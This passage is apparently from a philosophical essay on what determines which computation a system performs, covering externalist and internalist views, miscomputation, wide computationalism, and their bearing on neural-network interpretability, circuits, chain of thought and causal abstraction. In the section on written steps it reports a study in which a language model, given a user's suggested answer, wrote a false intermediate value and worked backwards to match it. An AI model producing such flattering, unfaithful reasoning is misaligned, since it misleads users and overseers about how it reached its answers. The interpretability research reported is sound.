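Interpretability researchers assign those contents afterwards, when they label features. They typically collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. They may also strengthen or suppress the feature and see how the output changes. Together, these methods examine the feature's causal role, meaning what activates it and how it affects the output.

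Both methods can fail to settle which label is correct, as they did for the two researchers who disagreed about h₁ in the small network. If that network's inputs ranged from 1 to 9, h₁ would activate most strongly on 9, 1. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations might choose the label "large drop" and miss the weaker response to 2, 1.

Egan's distinction supports the researcher who describes the network as computing |x₁ − x₂|. Her mathematical description has to cover a device's behaviour in any environment, and this function covers the inputs 5 and 9 as well as 1 and 2. The description "the pair contains 1 and 2 once each" covers only the original task, so it looks more like a gloss. But her view does not settle whether the invented network adds modulo 4 or multiplies modulo 5, because both functions are mathematical and well understood, and each covers all sixteen inputs.

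Shagrir's view implies that some changes of label matter more than others. For example, if we label Othello-GPT's features for the board squares by colour, a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn belong to different classes, but they belong to the same class if we label discs as the current player's or the opponent's. Switching between these labels regroups the positions, so for Shagrir it could change the computation. The regrouping would also matter on Egan's view, because she counts the grouping of physical states into vehicles as part of the theory.

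Other changes of label don't affect the grouping. Sun and Toneva's 2026 networks test whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation. Suppose that in one of the versions that work by counting, an internal state activates whenever a number appears twice. We would naturally label this state "repeat", but we could also label it "missing number", because in these lists a repeat always goes with an omission. Every list that activates the state fits both labels, and switching the state on leads the network to reject the list whichever label we use.

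For Egan, this relabelling would change only the gloss. Shagrir could also say that the computation is the same, because both labels group the same lists together. Burge could say that it has changed, because he thinks that specific contents contribute to computational identity. A label such as "number of repeats" would be a larger change. If the state grew stronger with each repeat, this label would separate lists that "repeat" groups together, and Shagrir could then say that the computation is different.

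The choice between "repeat" and "missing number" also affects what counts as a mistake. A list of nine different numbers has no repeat, but one of the ten numbers is missing. If the network could take such a list and the state stayed off, the state would be correct under the label "repeat" and mistaken under "missing number". If labels are a gloss, the network has calculated its usual function and we are judging it by two tasks. If the label is part of the computation, researchers need a reason to prefer one, and tests on lists of ten cannot provide it. Sun and Toneva can say which label they intended because they wrote the procedure, but a procedure produced by training has no author who intended a label.

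## Individuation by function in an environment

Several philosophers hold that a system's function, or other facts about its surroundings, can determine which of several rival computations it performs, without any appeal to representational content. Something can have a function without representing anything, as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

### Long-arm functions

Piccinini lets a system's surroundings matter, but only as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibres in an animal, or devices such as the keyboard in a computer. Nir Fresco calls this a short-arm strategy, because the inputs and outputs of the computation stay inside the system. On his own long-arm strategy, they can be things in the outside world, such as a seed that an animal sees.

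Fresco's main example is an imaginary subsystem in the brains of rodents. Its inputs are orexin, a hormone that signals hunger, and a visual signal that food is in sight. If its output is strong enough, the animal looks for food. A hopping mouse benefits from foraging only when it is hungry and can see food, so its subsystem computes AND. A golden hamster hoards food in its cheek pouches, so it benefits from foraging when either condition holds, and its subsystem computes OR. Fresco says that roughly the same subsystem can have either function, because it contributes to survival differently in the two species.

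But when only one input is positive, the hamster forages and the mouse doesn't, so something inside the two animals must differ. Perhaps the subsystem sends an intermediate signal, as the three-level device does, and the motor cortex acts on it in the hamster but not in the mouse. In that case the motor cortex determines the grouping, and we don't need to mention seeds. Fresco goes further because he thinks the subsystem's function is to respond to seeds, not to light from things that merely look like seeds. Which description of the input we choose affects whether the animal has made a mistake, but not whether the subsystem computes AND or OR.

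Fresco also imagines a surgeon swapping the two animals' subsystems. On theories that derive a part's function entirely from its evolutionary history, each subsystem keeps its old function in its new body. On more permissive theories, trial-and-error learning is also a kind of selection, so a transplanted subsystem could acquire a new function within one animal's lifetime. Only the permissive theories have much chance of applying to neural networks, which learn but don't reproduce.

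### The plankton

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf describe a case in which what an animal's visual system computes depends on its environment. An imaginary plankton has two light receptors. It drifts if both are dark, swims upwards if both receive bright light, and moves sideways in every other case. Its receptors and fins behave identically in two environments. In the first, its food is near the surface. Only swimming upwards reaches the food, so sideways movement belongs with drifting, and the visual system computes AND. In the second, the plankton needs to get away from neighbours that compete with it. Movement in any direction helps, so sideways movement belongs with swimming upwards, and the visual system computes OR.

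The three philosophers call a function more distal the further along a chain of effects it lies. A heart contracts, which pumps blood, which delivers oxygen, and they count all three effects as functions. They say to start with internal, proximal functions and to look further only if these are compatible with several computations. If the plankton had another internal component that became active only during upward movement, we could already identify the computation as AND from that component. We would need to look outside the plankton only if it was unclear what the component computed.

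They accept two consequences that internalists will dislike, since both allow physically identical plankton to differ in what they compute. If some of the plankton move to waters where the extra component stops using the visual system's output, the visual system no longer computes there, although nothing inside the plankton has changed. If an exact duplicate of an evolved component appeared in a plankton by chance, the visual system would not have the function of computing what the duplicate used it for, because no selection had taken place.

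Their account also doesn't always select a single computation. If the plankton benefits from both feeding and dispersing, its visual system has both functions, and the same sideways movement counts as a 0 in one computation and a 1 in the other. They accept that a system can perform two computations at once. A single three-valued function would be a simpler description and would predict every movement. They reply that we want to explain finding food and avoiding competitors, and that a two-valued description explains each better.

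Either account is an alternative to the semantic view only if a system can have such a function without representing anything. Hearts and wings have functions but represent nothing, and most theories that base representation on function require something more. Kim Sterelny, for example, requires a system to track the same thing through several different cues, so the rodents' subsystem, which detects seeds by sight alone, would not qualify. Fresco concedes that the subsystem does represent food on Ruth Millikan's more liberal theory. But its content would then derive from its function, so anyone who already knew the function would not need the content to decide whether the subsystem computes AND or OR.

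### When receptors and muscles are not enough

Harbecke and Shagrir (2019), in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, argue that Piccinini stops too early. They describe an aircraft marshaller, who guides pilots on the ground with arm signals. When he hears a beep in one ear of his headphones, he raises one arm, and when he hears beeps in both ears, he raises both. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when both arms are up and ignore a single raised arm. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots take off again if they see one or both arms raised. Harbecke and Shagrir conclude that he computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier, although the beeps and arm movements are the same in both places.

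The pilots' responses are enough to produce the two groupings. On the carrier, a raised arm conventionally means that a wheel is not properly out, but the groupings would be the same if the pilots responded by reflex and the signals meant nothing. The example thus supports Fresco's long-arm strategy as well as it supports Shagrir's semantic view. Shagrir has separate reasons for preferring content, and this argument doesn't depend on them.

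The computation also doesn't depend on exactly how the marshaller is connected to the pilots. In a variation, he sits in the control tower while colleagues whisper "beep" into his ears, and he presses buttons that raise a robot's arms on the runway. Harbecke and Shagrir think he performs the same computation as before. They infer that a computational explanation has to mention some general facts about the environment but can omit the causal chain that leads to it.

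They also imagine transplanting a retina into a heat detector that uses it only to carry heat. The retina receives the same light as before and gives off the same heat and electrical signals, but they deny that it still computes anything. This example is less convincing, because the electrical signals still mark the edges in the image. One could say that the retina computes what it did before and the detector doesn't use the result.

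### Richmond's cornea

In these examples, the rival computations are different ways of grouping the same states. Richmond argues in *Computational Externalism* that the environment can also affect which of a system's causes and connections belong to its computational structure. He distinguishes this from the question of how to classify a structure we have already identified. Egan and her critics were debating classification when they asked whether a visual mechanism that tracks edges performs the same computation as a duplicate that tracks shadows. Both sides assumed that the two mechanisms have the same structure.

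He illustrates the idea with a small visual network. Violet light excites unit A, and infrared light excites unit B. Unit A sends an excitatory signal to an output unit, and unit B sends it an inhibitory one. The output unit applies a function f, firing if its total input is above zero and otherwise staying silent. A cornea in front of units A and B blocks all infrared light.

Suppose the connection from A has a weight of ½ and the connection from B has a weight of −1, so the output is f(A/2 − B). With the cornea in place, B is always 0, so the output is f(A/2), which equals f(A) because halving a number doesn't change whether it is above zero. Now suppose the animal evolves a cornea that lets infrared through. If violet light raises A to 0.8 and infrared light raises B to 0.6, the results are as follows.

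| Light | Total input, old cornea | Output | Total input, new cornea | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | silent | 0 | silent |
| violet only | 0.4 | fires | 0.4 | fires |
| infrared only | 0 | silent | −0.6 | silent |
| both | 0.4 | fires | −0.2 | silent |

Richmond describes the first network as computing f(A) and the second as computing f(A/2 − B), although both have the same units and connections behind the cornea. In the first network, B is part of the causal structure but not of the computational structure.

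An internalist can reply that the network always computed f(A/2 − B) and B happened to be 0. Richmond does not try to refute this for the toy network. No science studies that network, so nothing constrains how we describe it. He turns instead to a case that scientists do study.

### Two and three dimensions of colour

The distant ancestors of today's Old World primates, the group that includes humans, had two types of cone, the cells in the retina that respond to colour. Richmond calls them S and M, for short and medium wavelengths. These animals had two-dimensional colour vision, meaning that a mixture of two fixed lights could match any colour they saw. Later mutations added a third type, L, for long wavelengths, and humans need three lights to match every colour. Having three types of cone isn't enough for this, because later cells must also compare their signals. One such comparison is

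aL(λ) − bM(λ)

where L(λ) and M(λ) are the responses of the L and M cones to light with the mix of wavelengths λ, and a and b are weights.

The later circuits apparently did not have to change to make this comparison. In 2009 Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to deliver the gene for a third cone pigment to the retinas of adult male squirrel monkeys, which naturally have two. The monkeys gained a third dimension of colour vision as soon as enough cones produced the pigment. Most researchers think this was too quick for early visual circuits to have rewired, though Richmond acknowledges that the evidence is not conclusive. Mice given a third pigment also gained a dimension, but they had the pigment throughout their development, so their circuits had more time to adapt.

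Vision scientists nevertheless say that these circuits compute something new. On one account, certain cells used to compare the cone at the centre of their receptive field with the cones around it, which helped the animal see shapes. Once the surrounding cones were a mixture of M and L, the same wiring produced a weighted L − M comparison. On another account, the cells used to perform a single computation, M − S, and now perform one of two, M − (S + L) if they have an M cone at the centre or L − (S + M) if they have an L cone there.

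The animals differ internally because one has an extra type of cone. Richmond argues that we cannot say why this difference changes the computation without referring to the environment. He does not argue that computation fails to supervene on what is inside the animal. The number of cone types cannot explain the change, because many women have four or five types connected to their colour vision and, apart from a few disputed cases, see no extra dimension of colour. Changes in neural activity cannot explain it either, because activity also changes whenever we close our eyes. He argues that the computation changes because the animal can now use differences between lights in its surroundings.

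This is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a single description, the centre cone's signal minus those of its neighbours, covers the wiring before and after the change. Richmond agrees that such a description would be accurate but replies that scientists leave those details out when they describe colour computations. An internalist can accept this as a fact about which descriptions vision scientists find useful. Second, a property can be intrinsic even if its definition mentions the environment. We can't define solubility in water without mentioning water, yet most philosophers consider it an intrinsic property of salt. An internalist could similarly treat a cone's sensitivity to various lights as intrinsic to the cone.

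Richmond extends his conclusion to explainable AI, the attempt to make AI systems' behaviour understandable. If computational structure depends on the environment, researchers have to study a network's training data, its test data and the data it will process in use. Examining a language model's activations wouldn't be enough to show that it uses a model of the world, because researchers would also need to know how those activations relate to its tasks. He suggests that this dependence on the environment explains why networks remain hard to interpret even though we can read every weight. But a network with billions of weights would be hard to interpret whether or not he is right, so the difficulty is not much evidence for his view.

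### Tucker's argument from miscomputation

Internalists also have an argument based on errors. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Chris Tucker defines miscomputation as computing that violates a norm for what the system should compute. A machine with a dead battery fails to perform its function, but it isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing. An account of miscomputation must therefore specify both what a system is computing and what it should be computing, and allow the two to differ.

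Tucker holds that what a system computes is individuated narrowly, because it depends only on the system's internal functional organisation. What the system should compute is individuated widely, since that depends on its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in something larger. If an engineer means to build a device that responds to three ranges of voltage but builds one that responds to two, the device computes one function when it should compute another.

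He thinks externalists struggle to explain such cases. His example is three devices that should all respond to a certain input with at most 5 V. The first does, the second gives 9 V, and the third is too badly broken to give any output. If their shared purpose determined what they compute, all three would compute the same function, which is absurd.

In a published comment on the paper, Piccinini replies that a device's purpose determines only how to group its voltages into digits. The digits it actually produces then determine what it computes. Suppose a device should turn 0, 1 into 1, 1, 0, with voltages up to 5 V counting as 0 and higher ones as 1. If it is damaged and turns 3 V and 7 V into three outputs of 3 V, it has computed 0, 0, 0, which is a miscomputation. Tucker objects that the output may have jammed at 3 V, in which case the device isn't computing. Piccinini could require that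 the inputs still affect the outputs. Tucker says that such repairs make externalism more complicated than his own view, but he needs the same requirement to exclude the jammed device, so this requirement doesn't make externalism more complicated than his view.

The two views disagree about a damaged three-level device. Suppose it serves as an AND gate in a machine that treats both low and middle voltages as 0, and a fault makes it respond to two low inputs with a middle output instead of a low one. On Piccinini's proposal, it still turns 0, 0 into 0, so it has not miscomputed. Tucker says a system should have whatever internal structure properly functioning versions of it have. By that rule, the device has miscomputed, although the machine works as well as ever. He could avoid this by counting the damaged device as functioning properly, but then the machine around it would determine which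 internal differences matter to proper functioning.

Tucker's argument therefore refutes the view that a system always computes what it is supposed to compute, but not the view that its surroundings help to group its states. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf can also explain errors, since they say the plankton miscomputes if it swims upwards in the dark. In the abstract of the published version, *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018), Tucker calls his position "(quasi-)individualist" and makes defending it a secondary aim.

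Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, rejects both sides' assumption that miscomputation exists. He holds that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, and that neither is a distinctively computational malfunction. If he is right, miscomputation cannot favour internalism or externalism, though both would still have to account for the failures that people call miscomputation.

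### Does training give a network a function?

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf require that a theory of function distinguish functions from lucky side effects, allow for failure, and help explain why a part exists. A theory that bases function on training can partly meet these requirements. Training changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the network's error, so a unit's effect on that error helps explain why it has its weights, even though no rival networks compete to survive. Some of what the unit does may be a side effect that never reduced the error. Ablation cannot identify such side effects, because it measures what a unit contributes now, not what training shaped it to do.

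Training alone cannot settle the dispute over the small network's output y. Suppose one team wants a network that checks pairs and another wants one that measures distances. Both train on the same four pairs, with targets for y of 0, 1, 1 and 0. If they start with the same weights and use the same procedure, training changes both networks in exactly the same way, so the training histories give no basis for assigning them different functions. Only the teams' intentions or their later use of the networks could do so. The histories would differ if the second team added the pair 5, 9 with a target of 4, because a network that measured distance would then have a smaller error than one that didn't.

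### Circuits that depend on the data

The same network can be put in the position of Richmond's visual system. Suppose it receives only pairs whose first number is at least as large as the second, such as 9, 5. The unit h₂, which calculates max(0, x₂ − x₁), is then always 0, and y is simply x₁ − x₂. A researcher who ablates h₂ by setting it to zero will find no effect and leave it out of the circuit. If unsorted pairs then start to arrive, h₂ becomes active and y is the distance |x₁ − x₂|, although no weight has changed. Richmond's reasoning suggests that the network used to compute subtraction and now computes distance. An internalist will say that it always computed distance and that the sorted pairs activated only half of the circuit.

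Researchers find something similar in language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, took four standard tasks, such as addition and recalling which object is in which box, and made several versions of each by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions of the same task. Their measure of success was

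faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over a particular wrong one. To calculate m(circuit), they used the overwriting test for sufficiency, and for m(nothing) they overwrote the circuit as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

In only 43 of the 136 pairs of versions compared across three models did each version's circuit also work on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that version of the task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. But for one task, completing a repeated sequence, the circuits worked in both directions for every pair of versions.

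Circuits in the small network would also transfer in only one direction. The circuit found on sorted pairs fails on unsorted ones because it lacks h₂, while the circuit found on unsorted pairs works on both. Rai and colleagues point out that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. Neither possibility requires the environment to determine what the network computes. An internalist can say that the network contains several mechanisms and that different prompts activate different ones.

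The experiment shows that the choice of data partly determines which circuit a researcher reports. When the team mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, they found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 15 per cent were also in the addition circuit but not the box circuit, 55 per cent were in the box circuit but not the addition circuit, and 28 per cent were in both. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a circuit is a single mechanism.

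Other circuits appear to be more stable. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) studies models that answer questions from a given passage. Ablating a circuit found on one set of questions reduced accuracy on three other sets more than ablating a random circuit did. This shows that the circuit is important for all of them, but not that it is sufficient on its own. Rai and colleagues tested sufficiency, so the two results are compatible.

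### Is an unfamiliar input an occasion for error?

Rai and colleagues used only tasks on which the models were reasonably accurate, so a circuit's failure on a new version of a task did not necessarily mean that the model had failed. A different question arises when a model gives an odd answer to an input unlike its training data, because one could say either that it has made a mistake or that it is now computing something else.

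In the small network, the pair 5, 9 was such an input, and y was 4. On Tucker's view, the network computed what it always computes, and whether 4 was an error depends on what it should have computed. The training data contained only 1s and 2s, so training did not establish what the network should output for 5 and 9. The researcher who thinks the network checks for a 1 and a 2 can call 4 wrong if she or the network's users wanted a 0 for every other pair. If nobody had decided what the network should do with such pairs, 4 was neither right nor wrong.

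Fresco, Artiga and Wolf's account implies that if the device around the network ignores y whenever a number is above 2, the network is like the plankton that moved to new waters. It keeps the function it acquired in training, but it isn't performing that computation on 5 and 9.

For Richmond, the answer depends on which environments count. Under what he calls narrow externalism, only the present environment helps determine a system's structure, while under broad externalism every environment of interest does, with none given priority. On the narrow view, changing the data can change the computation. He finds the broad view more plausible because scientists want a single theory that predicts responses to any stimulus. If we apply the broad view to sorted and unsorted pairs together, the small network computes distance throughout. But if every possible input counted, the network would compute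 the complete function that its weights define, which is also the internalist's answer. Broad externalism is therefore a distinct position for neural networks only if some inputs do not count, and Richmond leaves open which ones. He suggests that this may depend on where we want to explain a network's behaviour, or on what matters to the people it affects.

Dewhurst's two categories are useful here even for someone who believes in miscomputation. If a memory fault altered a weight, the network would have a hardware problem, and replacing the chip could fix it. The answer of 4 comes from working hardware, so it is closer to a programming error, except that nobody wrote the weights. If the researcher wants 0 for 5 and 9, she needs to add such pairs to the training data, and perhaps add more units to the network.

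## Where a computing system ends

Someone who thinks the environment helps determine what a system computes can still hold that all the computing happens inside the animal or device. Wilson's wide computationalism goes further by counting some things in the environment as parts of the computing system.

Wilson starts from the claim that computational analysis is neutral about location. He accepts a matching account of implementation, which does not require the physical states to lie inside a single body. Gabriel Segal, who defends individualism, allowed that wider systems were possible but held that, in fact, the largest integrated computing system is a whole person. Wilson therefore needed actual examples of wider systems.

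### How an ant finds its nest

One of his cases comes from C. R. Gallistel's research on animal navigation. An ant that has wandered off can keep track of its nest by dead reckoning, which means adding up its own movements:

displacement from the nest = sum of (speed × time × direction of travel)

The ant works out its direction of travel from the angle between its path and the sun, and from the sun's compass direction, which changes during the day. A second calculation gives the sun's compass direction from a sighting of the sun and the time on an internal clock. Suppose the sun is due east. An ant walks straight towards it at 20 cm a second for 50 seconds, then walks at the same speed for 25 seconds with the sun directly to its right. It has gone 10 metres east and 5 metres north, so the nest is 10 metres west and 5 metres south.

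Wilson argues that this computation extends beyond the ant. The sun's position and the ant's motion have a formal description too, and the process runs from them to the ant's representation of its location. He admits a narrower reading, on which the world and the ant have matching formal structures and psychologists study only the ant's. Some of Gallistel's own remarks favour this reading, since he says he wants to understand learning as something neurones do. Wilson replies that ants also correct their internal maps occasionally by taking fixes on nearby objects. A wide theory can treat these fixes as further steps of the computation, while a narrow theory has to explain them some other way.

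But a narrow theorist can treat the ant's reading of the sun as an input, like a keystroke on a calculator. Wilson's other example, a person multiplying on paper, is more convincing because the page holds a partial result that the person produced and will need again, whereas the ant only reads the sun.

### Turing's tape as a sheet of paper

Alan Turing introduced his machines by comparing them with a person calculating on paper. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a control with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the control reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the control's current state determine what it writes, whether it moves along the tape and which state it enters next.

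Cognitive scientists in the classical tradition, such as Allen Newell and Zenon Pylyshyn, put both the control and the tape of a Turing machine in the head. Wells (2005), in *Algorists, algorithms, and complexity*, argues that in Turing's comparison the control models the person's mind and the tape models the paper. He had already built a theory of cognition on this reading in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, where the brain is the control and the environment is the tape.

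Checking nested brackets shows what the control and the tape each contribute. Without a tape, the control has to keep track of open brackets using only its own states, so it fails once the nesting is too deep for their fixed number. With a tape, the same kind of control can cross off an innermost pair, then go back for the next. Robert Shaw and Michael McIntyre had objected that no organism has a Turing machine's infinite memory. On Wells's reading, an organism doesn't need infinite memory because the paper is the unlimited part.

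Wells also thinks that neural network models correctly treat the mind as a finite automaton but neglect the structure of its environment, according to *Conjure a sheep out of thin air*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book.

Turing's comparison supports the claim that when someone does long multiplication on paper, it is carried out by the control and the tape together, not by the control alone. The comparison doesn't establish that the tape is always outside the person, since someone who multiplies in her head may still use something that works like a tape.

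### Coupling and membership

Kersten (2016), in *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism*, accepts that computing systems can be wide but thinks Wilson's standard for computing is too permissive. Wilson requires only that causal transitions match formal ones, and Kersten objects that the weather and digestion would then count as computing. He uses Piccinini's mechanistic account instead and allows some of the mechanism's parts to be outside the body.

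Kersten's main example is a bat that finds objects by their echoes. The bat judges an object's height using the shape of its outer ear, which filters the returning sound before the brain processes it. Kersten counts the sound, the ear and the brain as one mechanism because the bat can detect height only when they work together, and because the sound and the ear help construct the information the brain uses.

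Opponents of the extended mind view reply that things can work together without being parts of one system. A kettle boils only while a power station supplies it, but the power station isn't part of the kettle. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the inference that something is part of a system because it is causally coupled to it. Robert Rupert argues from simplicity that if we can describe the same interactions by saying that an organism makes heavy use of its surroundings, we gain nothing by saying that its mind extends into them.

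In his later thesis, Kersten answers with Carl Craver's two-way test for mechanisms, by which something belongs to a mechanism if it is part of the whole and intervening on either changes the other. The multiplier's page passes because altering a figure on it changes her answer, and giving her a different problem changes the figures she writes. The bat's echoes also pass, since a bat that starts searching sends out the calls that produce them.

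Kersten's own example in the thesis works less well. A female cricket finds a mate by his song, with the help of a tube that connects her ears and favours sounds at around 4 to 5 kHz. Changing the song changes her search. But her search doesn't change his song, only the sound that reaches her as she moves, so the song looks more like an input than part of the computing system.

Passing Craver's test is also not enough to make something part of a computing system. Two chess players constantly change each other's moves, but each works out her own. The test avoids counting them as one system only because it requires a part-whole relation, which is what is in dispute. Kersten discusses a related objection from Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky, that the experiments would come out the same if the outside element were merely a cause and not a part. Kersten replies that only medium-independent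 vehicles can belong to a computing mechanism. This requirement excludes the power station but not a keystroke, which is medium-independent but still only an input to a calculator.

What belongs to the system then depends largely on which activity we want to explain. Kersten accepts this when he says that the description of an activity helps determine its parts. The page is part of multiplying 27 by 14 on paper, but not of remembering that 4 × 7 is 28. Both players are part of a game of chess, but only one is part of choosing a move. Once we have specified the activity, a reasonable sign that something belongs to it is that the device writes on it and later relies on what it wrote.

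### "Where" inside a network

Interpretability researchers also ask where a computation happens, but they mean which layers, units or connections carry it out. They search for these within a graph whose boundary they have already chosen. They can use ablation and patching to find which nodes in that graph matter, but not to find out whether the graph should have been larger.

The counter that added up successive values of the small network's output y was missing from the network's circuit for this reason. No experiment had excluded it. A researcher could add it to the graph and patch it like any other component. If she raised its value from 1 to 5 halfway through a list, the final total would be 4 too high. She would then know that the counter affects the total, but not whether it is part of the system.

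### A language model at work

The edge of the graph is harder to draw for a language model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure selects a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Between passes, the software usually keeps the vectors that the model's attention layers calculated for earlier tokens, so that later passes can use them. In a standard transformer, the text and the weights fully determine these vectors, so rerunning the model on the whole text after deleting them would reproduce them, apart from rounding differences. But they can contain intermediate results that don't appear in the text.

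Many models can also send requests to external tools, such as a calculator program, and can write notes to files that they read later.

| Possible part of the system | What a circuit found in one pass covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The forward pass | The steps from the text so far to the next token | Anything the model works out over several tokens |
| The stored vectors | How the model uses them, and how it produced them if the researcher also traces earlier positions | How the model produced them, if she takes them as given |
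| The generated text | How the model uses a token it has already written | How it came to write that token, including the choice among probable ones |
| Tools and files | How the model writes a request or reads a result | What the tool does in between, and any changes that other programs or people make to a file |

A single pass can contain several steps of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model wrote nothing down between the two steps, so a circuit for one pass could cover both. (The method is far from complete even within a pass. The team reported satisfying insight for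 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

### What written steps add

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence in a single pass. Suppose a prompt lists hundreds of swaps among five cups and asks for the final order. The model can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. If the model writes down the order after each swap, it only has to apply one swap per pass.

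Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much such writing can add. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the writing adds little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a slightly modified transformer can do anything a finite automaton can, including following the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input's length, a suitable transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The theorems concern idealised transformers, and they don't rule out doing some long tasks, such as totalling a long list, in one pass. The claim that a single pass can't follow the cups relies on widely accepted but unproved conjectures.

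The results fit Wells's picture well, with the network as a control of limited power and the text as a tape that it reads and extends. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes something like this control in transformers that keep track of a changing state by writing it down at each step. It locates a circuit for this in which neurones in the late layers matter most, and it identifies a set of neurones for each state. Different routes to the same state activated the same set, and different states activated different sets, with nearly 100 per cent accuracy on both measures. The circuit carries out the step from one state to the next, but the sequence of states exists only in the text and the vectors stored for it.

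To test whether a model relies on what it has written, researchers have to intervene on the text. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, using multiplication of long numbers and another task that requires intermediate results. The models did about as well when they removed everything from the written reasoning except the intermediate results. When they changed one of those results at random, later results and the final answer changed to match. By Kersten's standard, the written results are therefore good candidates for membership in the computing system. Storing the results as vectors instead of readable tokens didn't hurt performance, as Wilson's neutrality about location would lead us to expect.

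In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied longer reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. For each sentence of the model's reasoning, they sampled 100 alternative continuations, kept those whose replacement sentence had a different meaning, and compared the final answers. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits it takes to write the hexadecimal number 66666. Five hexadecimal digits at four binary digits each suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero drops out, so the answer is 19. The sentence that introduced a check by converting the number to decimal had an unusually large effect on whether the model got this right. This method follows influence through the text from one pass to the next, which a single-pass circuit leaves out, but it doesn't by itself identify the components that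 transmit the influence within each pass.

Written steps can also mislead readers about how the model reached them. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same Claude model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. A circuit for the pass that produced "0.8" showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. The written value was still part of the working, since the next step used it, but anyone who studied only the text would have thought the model had tried to calculate the cosine.

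### A running total with two readings

Counting generated text as part of a system can change which computation we attribute to it. Suppose someone asks a language model to add 1, 2 and 3 quarter turns, giving the total after each and returning to 0 whenever the count reaches 4. The model writes 1, 3, 2. For each new total, it needs only the last total and the next number in the list. If the text is outside the system, the network has performed three separate additions, whereas a system that includes the text has kept a running total.

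A second reader could take each numeral k to stand for 2^k modulo 5, as the second user of the invented network did. For this reader, the list is 2, 4, 3 and the model has written its running products, 2, 3, 4, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5, and 3 × 3 = 9, which is 4 modulo 5. The two readers can agree that the text is part of the system, and agree on every token and activation in the system, but still disagree about whether it keeps a running sum or a running product.

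The prompt contains the word "total", which supports the first reader's interpretation. If the text belongs to the system, so does this word. But its meaning depends on how people use English, which is outside even the enlarged system. A philosopher who appeals to that meaning therefore individuates the computation widely. A follower of Dewhurst can say that the system performs a single operation on numerals and that both readers have added an interpretation.

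The location can also vary while the computation stays the same. If one model writes its running total in the text and another carries it forward as a vector, but both update it by the same steps, an account based on functional organisation can treat them as performing the same computation. Fuentes therefore gives one set of conditions for what belongs to a mechanism and another for when two mechanisms are of the same type.

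## From circuit to algorithm: causal abstraction

Researchers who have found a circuit usually want to say which algorithm it carries out, and causal abstraction gives them a way to test that claim. They write the algorithm as a second causal system, intervene on the network and the algorithm in corresponding ways, and check whether the results correspond. This is a demanding version of the matching account of implementation, because the match has to hold under intervention as well as when the network runs undisturbed. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers had already applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains.

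### Two causal models and a map between them

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule for computing its value from other variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its units, and an algorithm is one whose variables are its intermediate results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls the network the low-level model L and the algorithm the high-level model H. Running a model means computing the value of every variable. Researchers intervene on a model by replacing one or more of its rules, usually with a fixed value, and then running the model with the other rules unchanged.

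Comparing the two models requires two maps. One, τ, turns a state of the whole network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting state. On the right, she translates the intervention first, applies it to the algorithm and runs that. Both routes must end in the same state.

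This condition establishes that the two models agree, but not where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. Constructive abstraction therefore adds an alignment, which gives each variable its own group of units and a rule for computing the variable's value from their activations. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two units calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), as h₁ and h₂ do in the small network. The alignment assigns both units to one variable that records whether the two inputs are the same. Its value is "same" when the units have equal activations, which happens only when both are 0.

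### Swapping in a value from another run

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the result. The researcher runs the network on a source input and copies the activations she has aligned with one of the algorithm's variables into a run on a base input. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and uses its output as her prediction of the patched network's output.

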